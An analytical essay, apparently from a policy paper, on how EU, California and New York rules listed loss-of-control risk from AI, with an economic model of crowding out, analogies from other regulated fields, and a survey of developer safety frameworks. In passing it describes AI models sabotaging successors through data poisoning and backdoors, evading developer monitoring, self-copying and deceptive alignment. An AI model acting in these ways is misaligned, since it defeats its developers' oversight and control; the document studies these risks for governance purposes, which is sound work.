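A less visible change probably mattered more for testing. In the European Commission's third draft, developers could define risk tiers by capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes, scenarios or estimates of risk, in any combination. In the drafters' partial example for loss of control, the unacceptable tier covered a model that sabotages the development of later models by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors (hidden access points) into the code that runs them.

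That tier describes something a model does. Four months later, Measure 4.1 of the final Code required every tier to be defined by capabilities and made propensities an optional addition. To keep the draft's example, a developer would have to rewrite it, perhaps to describe a model that is able to sabotage its successors.

No public explanation accompanied this change, but the third draft suggests one possible reason. It narrowed a forecasting duty so that developers would have to predict only when they would reach dangerous capabilities, because stakeholders had objected that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The drafters may have applied the same reasoning to the tiers. The worry is sensible for outcomes, but it is a weaker reason for making propensities optional, since a tester can at least observe how a model behaves before any harm occurs.

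The third draft also made tiers compulsory only for the selected risks, again after stakeholders said that tiers did not suit every risk. Nobody seems to have concluded that tiers might also suit some of the four selected risks poorly.

### The dispute over present and extreme harms

Fundamental-rights groups objected strongly to the cut from six risks to four. One of the most detailed objections came from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that recital 110 explicitly names discrimination and privacy, so a code that makes them optional departs from the Act. Developers had to select an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high impact capabilities" of their models. In CDT's view, this "encourages providers to sidestep consideration of fundamental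 rights risks". Outside assessors would not correct the omission, because they had to examine only the risks that the developer had selected.

The drafters based their reply on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. In the third draft, they called the risks they had removed serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and named the EU's data-protection regulation and its two main laws on online platforms. When the final Code came out, the chairs defended the same focus in a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and wanted the Commission to confirm that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

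The drafters have the better case on the wording of the definition. CDT's main counterexample is research on dialect, which found that larger language models understood African American English better and could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that a rights harm can get worse as models improve, but it doesn't show that the harm is specific to the most advanced models, since small and old models discriminate too. By contrast, a model that evades its developer's monitoring needs abilities that earlier models lacked.

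CDT is more convincing on the other laws. The risk-assessment duties in the Digital Services Act fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that only develops models can fall outside them. The Digital Markets Act doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights. The AI Act's own rules on high-risk uses apply mostly to whoever builds a product on a model, and a hospital's software supplier, for example, can do little about bias in a model it bought. If the drafters left these risks out because other laws covered them, that coverage has considerable gaps.

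CDT also pointed out that the first *International AI Safety Report* had recognised privacy and environmental risks as systemic. Yoshua Bengio led that report and chaired one of the Code's working groups, so he may have had considerable influence on the decision to list loss of control, but the published drafts don't establish this. The drafters already had the category from recital 110, and they left out other risks that his report included.

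Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, many of them from small teams, raised a different objection. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it argued that the selected risks would exclude smaller actors and researchers from developing the technology. Of the four risks, it considered cyber offence "by far the most concrete" and the kind that developers can measure. The company has an interest in lighter duties for the people who use its site, but its point about measurement is fair, and the final Code accommodated it by tying all four risks to measurable capabilities. If legislators listed only the risks that testers can already measure, they would leave out loss of control, which needs more research because testers cannot yet measure it.

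Safety researchers mostly welcomed the list of four risks. Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, defended the list in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He called it "a significant improvement" because no company's safety framework at the time dealt comprehensively with all four.

The final Code moved partway toward the rights groups' position. Developers now have to draw on discrimination, privacy and the other formerly optional examples when they compile their own list of possible risks. The drafters also added disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values, a possible source of loss of control. In its *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomed this as the end of a "problematic distinction" between selected and other risks. That is too generous, because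 the Code dropped the labels but still has four compulsory risks, which don't include discrimination.

Both sides assumed that listing a risk would change what companies do. They could be right, but neither offered evidence from AI developers. CDT objected to what the drafters had left out and did not ask them to remove loss of control. Loss of control and the omitted risks compete only if a company's safety team has a fixed budget, and none of these submissions contains figures on that.

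### California's second attempt

California's first bill on the subject, SB 1047, had no entry for loss of control, but it dealt with the problem in other ways. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final version defined "critical harm" by four routes:

- a CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
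- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The third route covers much of what people fear from an uncontrolled model, and the fourth could cover the rest. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Its definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing things no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

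Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in high-risk settings. He thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He did not specifically object to the bill's treatment of autonomous behaviour, so the veto is poor evidence that California had rejected loss of control as a concern.

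Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group adopted the division of risks in the *International AI Safety Report* and made recommendations on transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It did not propose a statutory risk list, but the pairing of malicious uses and malfunctions in SB 53's findings most likely reached the statute through its report.

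SB 53, also by Wiener, began in early 2025 as a narrower bill, largely about whistleblowers. An early version used the term "critical risk" and set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted law uses "catastrophic risk" and more than 50. Halving the threshold probably changes little for loss of control, because a harmless escape falls below both numbers and the disasters people worry about are far above them.

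Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which did not name evasion of control as a route to catastrophe. Its successor, California's SB 53, does. But SB 53 requires much less of developers overall, and it omits SB 1047's catch-all for comparable harms and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

### New York's change of list

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention that, if a person committed it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

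The 2025 act did not list evasion of control as a category of harm in this definition. Its section on testing, however, required developers to describe how they checked whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The phrase is nearly identical to the one in California's list. One bill's wording may come from the other, or both may come from an earlier draft, but the texts alone don't show which.

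Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and presented the agreed version as a common benchmark with California. The amendment of March 2026 replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", which includes a clause on evading control. The public documents suggest that evasion of control became a listed risk in New York because the two states wanted matching rules. They contain little evidence that legislators had reconsidered how dangerous it was.

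The amendment added evasion to the definition but weakened the duties around it. The 2025 act prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amended act has no such prohibition. The amendment also removed the explicit duty to describe tests for evasion, which was New York's most direct question to developers about control, and narrowed the incidents that they have to report. A researcher who counted mentions of control in the risk list would still record an increase in 2026.

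### Whether the laws copied the companies

One could argue that the lists can't have steered anyone, because legislators only wrote down what developers were already doing. New York's amending bill gives this some support. According to its findings, major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, but the law was needed because not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. ALLAI made the same point about the EU as a criticism, arguing that the Code's required documents "effectively formalise existing industry practices" and naming the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also complained that the drafters held several closed workshops with the companies toward the end, after the open rounds of feedback.

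The change to the risk tiers fits this account. According to Papadatos, companies typically compared a model's test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the risk itself. The third draft would have allowed different kinds of tier, but the final Code required tiers to be based on capability, which was closer to what companies already did. This doesn't prove that they asked for the change, since the Act's definition of systemic risk also favoured basing tiers on capability.

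The argument is weaker for the risk categories, because the companies had no single list for legislators to copy. Papadatos found that Anthropic's framework did not address manipulation or comprehensively cover cyber offence, and that Meta's omitted loss of control. The EU took the framework and its thresholds from industry practice, but required every signatory to cover risks that some companies had left out.

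"Voluntary" practice was also partly a response to governments. Before the 2023 summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did so within weeks. By then the government had already chosen misuse and loss of control as the summit's two main subjects. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and the Code's drafters later cited those promises. Companies and governments had been copying each other for about two years before the first of these rules took effect, so company documents from before August 2025 may already reflect some government influence.

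Meta would have been the clearest test, because the Code's list required companies to address loss of control and Meta's framework did not cover it, but Meta declined to sign the Code.

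## Theory and experience from other regulated fields

AI companies were already working on most of the listed risks before any law named them, but a law can still change how much a company gains from working on each one. Naming a risk could also increase the total work on it. A developer that must assess loss of control has to find someone to do it, and that person then has reasons to build tests and ask for computing time. Outside evaluators can sell a service that companies now need, and young researchers may take the listing as a sign that the subject has a future.

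Regulatory risk lists could also crowd out attention to loss of control, because they name weapons and cyberattacks too, and the law may give a company a much stronger reason to work on those.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in ordinary jobs where an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that appear on standardised tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the better contract even if good test data exist and teachers respond strongly to money, because teachers respond partly by shifting attention away from whatever the tests miss.

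### A model of divided effort

A simplified version of their model fits an AI developer. Let *m* be its effort on misuse and *l* its effort on loss of control. The developer chooses both to maximise

a·m + b·l − ½(m² + l²) − g·m·l

Here *a* and *b* are what another unit of each kind of work is worth to the developer, including avoided fines, a better reputation and the satisfaction of staff who care about the risk. The squared terms make each extra unit of work cost more than the last. The final term makes the cost of each kind of work depend on how much of the other the developer does. If *g* is positive, more of one makes the other more expensive, for example because both need the same few specialists, and economists call the tasks substitutes. If *g* is negative, more of one makes the other cheaper, for example because both use the same test infrastructure, and economists call the tasks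 complements.

The developer keeps adding work of each kind until another unit costs as much as it brings in. For misuse this gives a = m + g·l, and for loss of control b = l + g·m. Solving the two equations together gives

l = (b − g·a) / (1 − g²)

The formula for *m* is the same with *a* and *b* swapped. Both formulas hold when *g* is between −1 and 1 and neither effort comes out negative. The numbers in the following table are made up for illustration.

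| Case | g | a | b | Effort on misuse | Effort on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Law rewards only misuse work | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Law names both, but loss of control is hard to measure | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Law rewards both equally | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared infrastructure, no law | −0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
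| Shared infrastructure, law rewards only misuse work | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.87 | 1.47 |

The second case shows crowding out in its simplest form. The company's total safety effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, while its effort on loss of control halves. The company could still truthfully say that its total safety effort was higher than ever.

The third case is closer to the EU Code, which names both kinds of risk. The value of loss-of-control work rises only to 1.1 because a regulator can credit a company only for work it can recognise as good, and few settled tests exist for this risk. The Code's rule that risk tiers must rest on capabilities probably widens the gap. Effort on loss of control ends up at 0.47, still below its starting point of 0.67. To return to that level, *b* would have to rise by *g* times the rise in *a*, which in this example is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

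Naming loss of control in the law still helped. The figure fell from 0.67 before the law to 0.47 after it, but it would have fallen to 0.33 if the law had rewarded only misuse work. A researcher who only compared the company before and after the law might wrongly blame the entry for the decline.

With shared infrastructure, the same increase in the reward for misuse work raises effort on loss of control from 1.33 to 1.47, even if the law never mentions loss of control. Both figures are higher than in the earlier cases because sharing makes all the work easier, so only the change matters. The disagreement over whether lists crowd out work on loss of control is therefore largely about the sign of *g*.

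Testing for misuse can take effort away from testing for loss of control, but it can also support it. An engineer who spends a month on a biological weapons test can't spend that month watching agents for unprompted attempts to copy themselves. But a developer that builds a secure sandbox and good tools for running agents can use them to test for several risks. Cyber tests also produce direct evidence about loss of control, since a model that can break into a network has one of the abilities it would need to escape from its developer. A test of pathogen knowledge provides much less evidence of this kind. "Misuse" covers several tasks, and I expect *g* to be lower for cyber offence than for biology.

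The value of *g* probably also depends on how long the company has to adjust. In the month before a release, the safety team can't grow, so every extra test takes time from another one, but over three years the company can hire and train more people. Crowding out is therefore most plausible soon after a law takes effect or when a company is rushing a release.

### Ways to protect work that is hard to measure

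Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second way remains. With the cost function above and perfect measurement of misuse work, their formula sets the best reward for misuse work at its value to the regulator minus *g* times the value of loss-of-control work. If another unit of either is worth 1 and *g* is 0.5, the regulator should reward misuse work at half its value.

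Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If time spent on one task reduces the time left for the other, and the unmeasured task is essential, any bonus for punctuality makes the contract worse, because the builder puts all paid effort into finishing on time and none into careful work. They offer this as a reason why home-remodelling contracts so rarely include a bonus for punctuality.

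Few people would want a regulator to relax its demands on biological weapons tests to protect research on loss of control, and doing so would also be a bad trade if *g* turned out to be small or negative. A more useful result of theirs is that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, even if the two are equally skilled. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks then has no better-rewarded tasks to switch to.

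For an AI developer, this would mean a separate loss-of-control team with its own budget, and managers could not reassign its members when a weapons test fell behind schedule. The EU Code does not require this separation. Its requirement for independent outside evaluators comes closer, because a company can't easily reassign another firm's staff. But evaluators also have limited staff, and if their clients mostly pay for cyber tests, they too could pull staff away from loss-of-control work.

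### What the model leaves out

In the model, the developer can reduce its effort on loss of control as far as it likes, whereas the EU Code's compulsory evaluations set a minimum. How much this helps depends on how high the minimum is. In the second case above, a minimum of 0.3 would change nothing, while 0.6 would prevent most of the fall.

The difficulty of measurement is also fixed in the model. In practice, someone who has to test for loss of control might invent a better test, which could help regulators recognise good work and so raise *b*. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt the pessimistic cases. A list could reduce work on loss of control in its first year but increase it by its fifth, so an early study might be wrong about the direction of the eventual effect.

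Effort is also a poor measure of knowledge. A hundred hours spent rerunning an old benchmark would count the same in the model as a hundred hours spent on an experiment that changes how people understand the risk. The model also leaves out universities, government institutes and rival companies. If developers hire more people to test for loss of control, some will come from universities, so total research could grow by less than the increase in the companies' own figures.

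The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from pay and the organisation of firms. In electronics, for example, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This fits the prediction that employers avoid strong incentives where measurement is poor, but it does not measure how much attention moves when a government introduces strong incentives anyway.

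### Targets in English health care

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides more direct evidence. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation, including hospital trusts and ambulance services, a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which it designated as key targets. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results were at greater risk of losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared results before and after the ratings began, and compared England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

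Reported performance on the targets improved dramatically:

- In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By April to June 2004, only 5.3% did.
- In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital admission. The figures were 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.
- Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. After this became a key target for the ratings in 2002–03, the worst service reached nearly 70%.

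The eight-minute ambulance target had existed since 1996, but for years some services missed it by a wide margin. Performance jumped when the government tied the target to a published score and to managers' careers. Naming the goal seems to have achieved much less than adding consequences. By analogy, listing loss of control in a law may matter less than whether a regulator ever questions a developer's work on it.

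Some of the reported improvement did not happen. In a third of ambulance services, investigators found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The recorded times showed an odd spike just at the limit. The share of emergency calls that services logged as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%. In emergency departments, 96% of patients were seen within the four-hour limit in 2004–05 according to official figures, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

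The clearest case of crowding out came from an eye department at a major hospital. It met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to incident records, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. In the model's terms, *g* was large, because new and returning patients needed the same doctors and appointment slots.

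A good rating was also weak evidence of the quality of care that the targets did not measure. Bevan and Hood cite a study of adult intensive care that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical quality. They could not determine how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed the targets. The journalist Nicholas Timmins later took a more favourable view. He had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by focusing managers on waiting times. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes him in an account of Bevan's research. Both views can be right, because the targets could have shortened waits for most patients while harming some whose care went unmeasured.

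The comparison with AI has serious limits. The targets in the NHS required specific results, such as a time limit in minutes, whereas the AI lists mostly require assessments and documents. No AI regulator gives developers a yearly score, and a safety manager at an AI company is unlikely to lose their job over one weak evaluation. AI developers should therefore feel less pressure both to game the rules and to improve.

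The AI case is also more worrying because a low score on a self-replication test has value only if it helps predict what the model will do later. A shorter wait helps a patient directly, so even a crude target could do some good. In the surveys, patients contradicted the official figures, but few people outside a developer can check its account of how its models behave during internal use.

The four-country comparison is imperfect because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also differed from England in health policies besides star ratings. But the comparison does make it unlikely that a UK-wide change explains England's improvement.

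### How organisations adapt to being measured

Economic models usually take an organisation's goals as given. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder argued in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) that measurement can change what people in an organisation think their work is. They studied American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. They used "reactivity" to mean people changing their behaviour in response to being measured.

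They described two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A small difference in rank may begin as statistical noise, but students then choose the higher-ranked school, and the difference becomes real. The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. Once a school's test scores, reputation and job placements all feed into one number, its dean can see which would raise the number most easily, and qualities outside the formula become easier to overlook.

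Law schools worked out which parts of the ranking formula they could influence and designed strategies around them. Some set target scores for admissions and spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test results. Some moved students with weaker scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count. Careers staff tracked down graduates to record their employment status, which took time they could have used to help students find jobs.

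Something similar could happen to a safety team whose work feeds into a table of risk tiers. Managers would first ask which tests the table requires. After a few years they might hire people who are good at those tests, promote the ones who finish them on time and describe the whole subject in terms of the tiers. A researcher who wanted to study how a model behaves over several weeks of ordinary work would have trouble explaining where the result should go. Extra money might not bring back the neglected research by then, because nobody on the team would want to do it. The multitask model leaves out this possibility, since its developer returns to the old balance as soon as the rewards do.

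The analogy is weakest on competition. Law schools compete for places in a public ranking, where one school can rise only if another falls, whereas developers that follow the EU Code choose their own tiers and aren't ranked. Their assessments also have fewer readers than the ranking, and many of those readers are specialists who might notice a missing experiment. Reactivity is also not always harmful, because an organisation that reshapes itself around a test may become better at its job if the test measures something important.

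### When company practice defines compliance

A law can also lose much of its force if regulators learn what it means from the companies they regulate. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed this argument from the history of American employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in very general terms, so employers had to work out what compliance involved. Many introduced grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Personnel specialists and lawyers recommended these to other employers, and they became the normal signs of a responsible company. Judges then began to treat the procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated.

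Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to govern. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to company procedures, eventually inferring from the mere presence of these procedures that the company had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to do this when the people suing had little power.

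This is good evidence that courts changed how they judged compliance, but weaker evidence about discrimination itself, because a grievance procedure can help some workers even if judges give it too much credit. Showing that the procedures were ineffective would also require comparing what happened to workers in companies with and without them.

In her review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec picked out three conditions from the book that encourage such symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules for companies. She was writing about financial regulation, but all three also apply to loss of control of AI. The laws word the risk differently, and researchers have no agreed measure of success. Most companies will also learn about the rules partly from law firms, whose summaries can depart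 from the text, as Wiley's did on New York's control clause.

One way this process could happen is through the EU Code's "state of the art" standard. An official judging whether an evaluation meets the standard will naturally look at what other leading developers do. If they all run the same two capability tests, those tests could become the expected level of care, even if everyone acts in good faith. A company that ran a longer study of its model's propensities would then be doing more than regulators expect, at its own expense.

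The state laws could produce a similar result in a different way. They require a developer to follow the framework it has written, which gives company lawyers a reason to copy cautious wording that other companies have used. After a few years the frameworks might look very alike, and regulators could take this as a sign that the industry had found the right approach.

The AI Office is better placed to resist this than the judges were. It can employ technical staff, ask for more information and consult outside scientists, whereas a judge mostly sees the evidence the two sides bring. The rules are also new, and the process Edelman and colleagues studied took decades. Their account is more useful as a reason to watch how regulators come to define an adequate test than as a prediction of what developers will do in 2027.

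### American research on dangerous pathogens

Another set of US rules, covering dangerous pathogens and toxins listed as "select agents", offers a test of how a government list affects research on what it names. Congress tightened these rules after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could handle select agents, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 added registration and security requirements for laboratories. Many scientists feared that these burdens would drive researchers out of the field.

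Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, checked this by counting publications on two listed agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws. Research grew overall after 2002, as measured by the number of papers, the number of researchers and the rate at which new authors arrived. More organisations also took part, and they collaborated more with one another.

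The cost figures gave a less encouraging picture. The later review *Pathogen Security* reports how many research papers each million dollars of funding produced:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, not on the list | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

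*Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections, was the comparison. Papers about it also became more expensive, by a factor of 1.5, so part of the increase for anthrax and Ebola probably had nothing to do with the new rules. Dividing by 1.5 leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. This adjustment is rough because it uses rounded averages.

Even the adjusted figures don't isolate the effect of the rules. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research rose sharply after 2001, and a laboratory may spend a large grant on buildings, equipment and training long before it publishes anything. Comparison with *Klebsiella* can't correct for an increase in funding that went mainly to other organisms. *Pathogen Security* adds that the study did not consider the nature of the research, and some kinds of experiment cost far more than others. Dias and colleagues acknowledged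 that their data were soft.

The most important difference from AI is that the pathogen rules burdened research on listed items, whereas the AI lists require it. In the multitask model, the pathogen rules made each unit of work more burdensome, while a list like the EU Code's increases the reward for it. The loss of efficiency in pathogen research therefore does not predict what will happen to research on loss of control.

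Paper counts can mislead about the effects of regulation. The fear of bioterrorism that led Congress to tighten the rules also brought in money and researchers, so the growth in papers might suggest that the regulatory burdens had encouraged the work. Fear of loss of control could likewise produce both a law and more research. A count can also rise while each dollar produces less research, so counts of AI benchmarks call for caution.

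AI rules may also impose a small version of the pathogen burden. If a developer runs a long study and finds that its model occasionally tries to copy itself, the developer might have to delay releasing the model under the EU Code. A competitor that never ran the study would have no result to explain. The Code's requirements for state-of-the-art evaluation and a safety margin reduce the competitor's advantage, but only if the AI Office notices that the competitor didn't run the study.

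## What developers wrote before and after the lists

Developers' safety frameworks changed after July 2025, and some of the new wording comes directly from the laws. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a second framework to meet their legal duties, and both documents treat loss of control as a separate category. But most of the older frameworks already covered part of this risk under names like autonomy, deceptive alignment or AI self-improvement. The thresholds and safeguards have changed much less than the labels.

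The most useful documents for this comparison appeared between September 2025 and May 2026, when their writers knew about the new rules but the break-ins of summer 2026 had not happened yet. Later documents reflect both the rules and the break-ins. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised in August 2026 to rewrite its main framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In late September it was working on another framework for training runs, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

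### Older names for the same risk

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records that the second version, from February 2025, dealt with misuse and deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well under observation while pursuing other goals. A model met Google's threshold for this risk if it had enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

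Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses almost the same sentence. Google had therefore chosen its main threshold for loss of control five months before the EU published the final Code. Drafts of the Code were already public and could have influenced Google, but Google did not need the final list to write the threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 addressed the risk less directly, through a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

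The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. That February, Microsoft had published a framework with a category for advanced autonomy, and Amazon had published one with a category for automated AI research. xAI's draft framework from the same month used the words "loss of control". Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

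By December 2025 twelve developers had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed this kind of policy in 2023. The French developer Mistral was not among the twelve, although it had signed the EU Code. The Code requires signatories to have a framework, but they have to publish a summary of it only if that is necessary to deal with the risks, so Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see.

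| Developer and document | Date | Loss of control or near equivalent | Tier | Tests | Safeguard that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | February 2025 | Deceptive alignment | Stealth and situational awareness, with no number | Tests of those abilities | Monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Machine-learning research and misalignment | The same abilities, plus two levels for AI research | Early-warning evaluations and Google's own research speed | Risk assessment, then monitoring or other limits if needed |
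| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | AI self-improvement | Two levels, High and Critical | Capability evaluations | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Evaluations it doesn't name | General safeguards, none tied to a particular tier |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 2025 | Automated AI research | AI R&D-4 and a higher level | AI research tasks and staff judgment | Written case on misalignment |
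| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Sabotage and loss of control | Tiers based on capability | Capability evaluations | Mitigations for the listed risks |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Loss of control | Lying in fewer than half of test cases | MASK, an honesty benchmark | Restricted access or temporary shutdown |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | July 2025 | None | None | None | None |
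| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Advanced autonomy | Four levels, low to critical | Benchmarks, then a deeper assessment | Added safeguards before release |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Automated AI research | One threshold | Benchmarks and expert testing | Added safeguards before release |
| Mistral | December 2025 | No published framework | | | |

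Automated AI research appears so often in the table because many people expect it to be a route to loss of control. If models do most of the work of building their successors, people may lose track of what the successors are like. But a model could be dangerous long before it is a good researcher, for instance by sabotaging the code it writes, and a threshold for research ability would not detect that.

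### Google's threshold for stealth

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind sorts thresholds into two kinds. A Critical Capability Level marks the point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm, and a Tracked Capability Level marks a lower but still "significant" risk. The threshold for stealth and situational awareness is now a Tracked Capability Level. In earlier versions it was a critical level, though in a domain that Google DeepMind called exploratory.

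This makes the threshold firmer, because Google now has to carry out periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches it. These must cover high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. But the threshold is also weaker in one respect, because a model at the lower level doesn't need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google requires one only at a critical level, and the critical levels in this domain concern how far a model speeds up or takes over AI research.

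Google can approve a model above the stealth threshold if it finds that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The threshold is based on capability, but the decision can also depend on behaviour, which is close to what one would want for loss of control. However, models reach this threshold by being good at recognising their situation and avoiding basic oversight, so their good behaviour in tests is the hardest to trust.

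*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research institute GovAI, called this threshold "notably vague" and arguably the most important of the new ones to get right. It also objected that Google had not specified which evaluations would show that a model had reached the threshold. Google's levels for AI research are easier to check. Google reaches the first level when models have substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, so it can look at its own records as well as test scores.

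Parts of the 2026 text resemble EU law. Google uses the AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities", refers to "post-market monitoring", and pairs propensities with affordances, as the Code does. A footnote also shows how regulatory language can spread between companies. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the documents listed as informing the framework included Anthropic's voluntary policy. By April 2026, the list also included Anthropic's announcement of its framework for SB 53.

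### Harmful manipulation as a tracer

It is hard to tell what prompted a developer to add a passage on loss of control, because all three rulebooks mention the risk in some form and developers were worried about it anyway. Additions about harmful manipulation are easier to trace. The EU list names that risk and the state lists don't, so a company that added it after July 2025 was probably responding at least partly to the EU.

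OpenAI is the clearest case. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. It planned to address the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models after release. Only a month earlier, the third draft of the Code had made assessing harmful manipulation compulsory, so the draft list evidently didn't stop OpenAI from dropping the risk.

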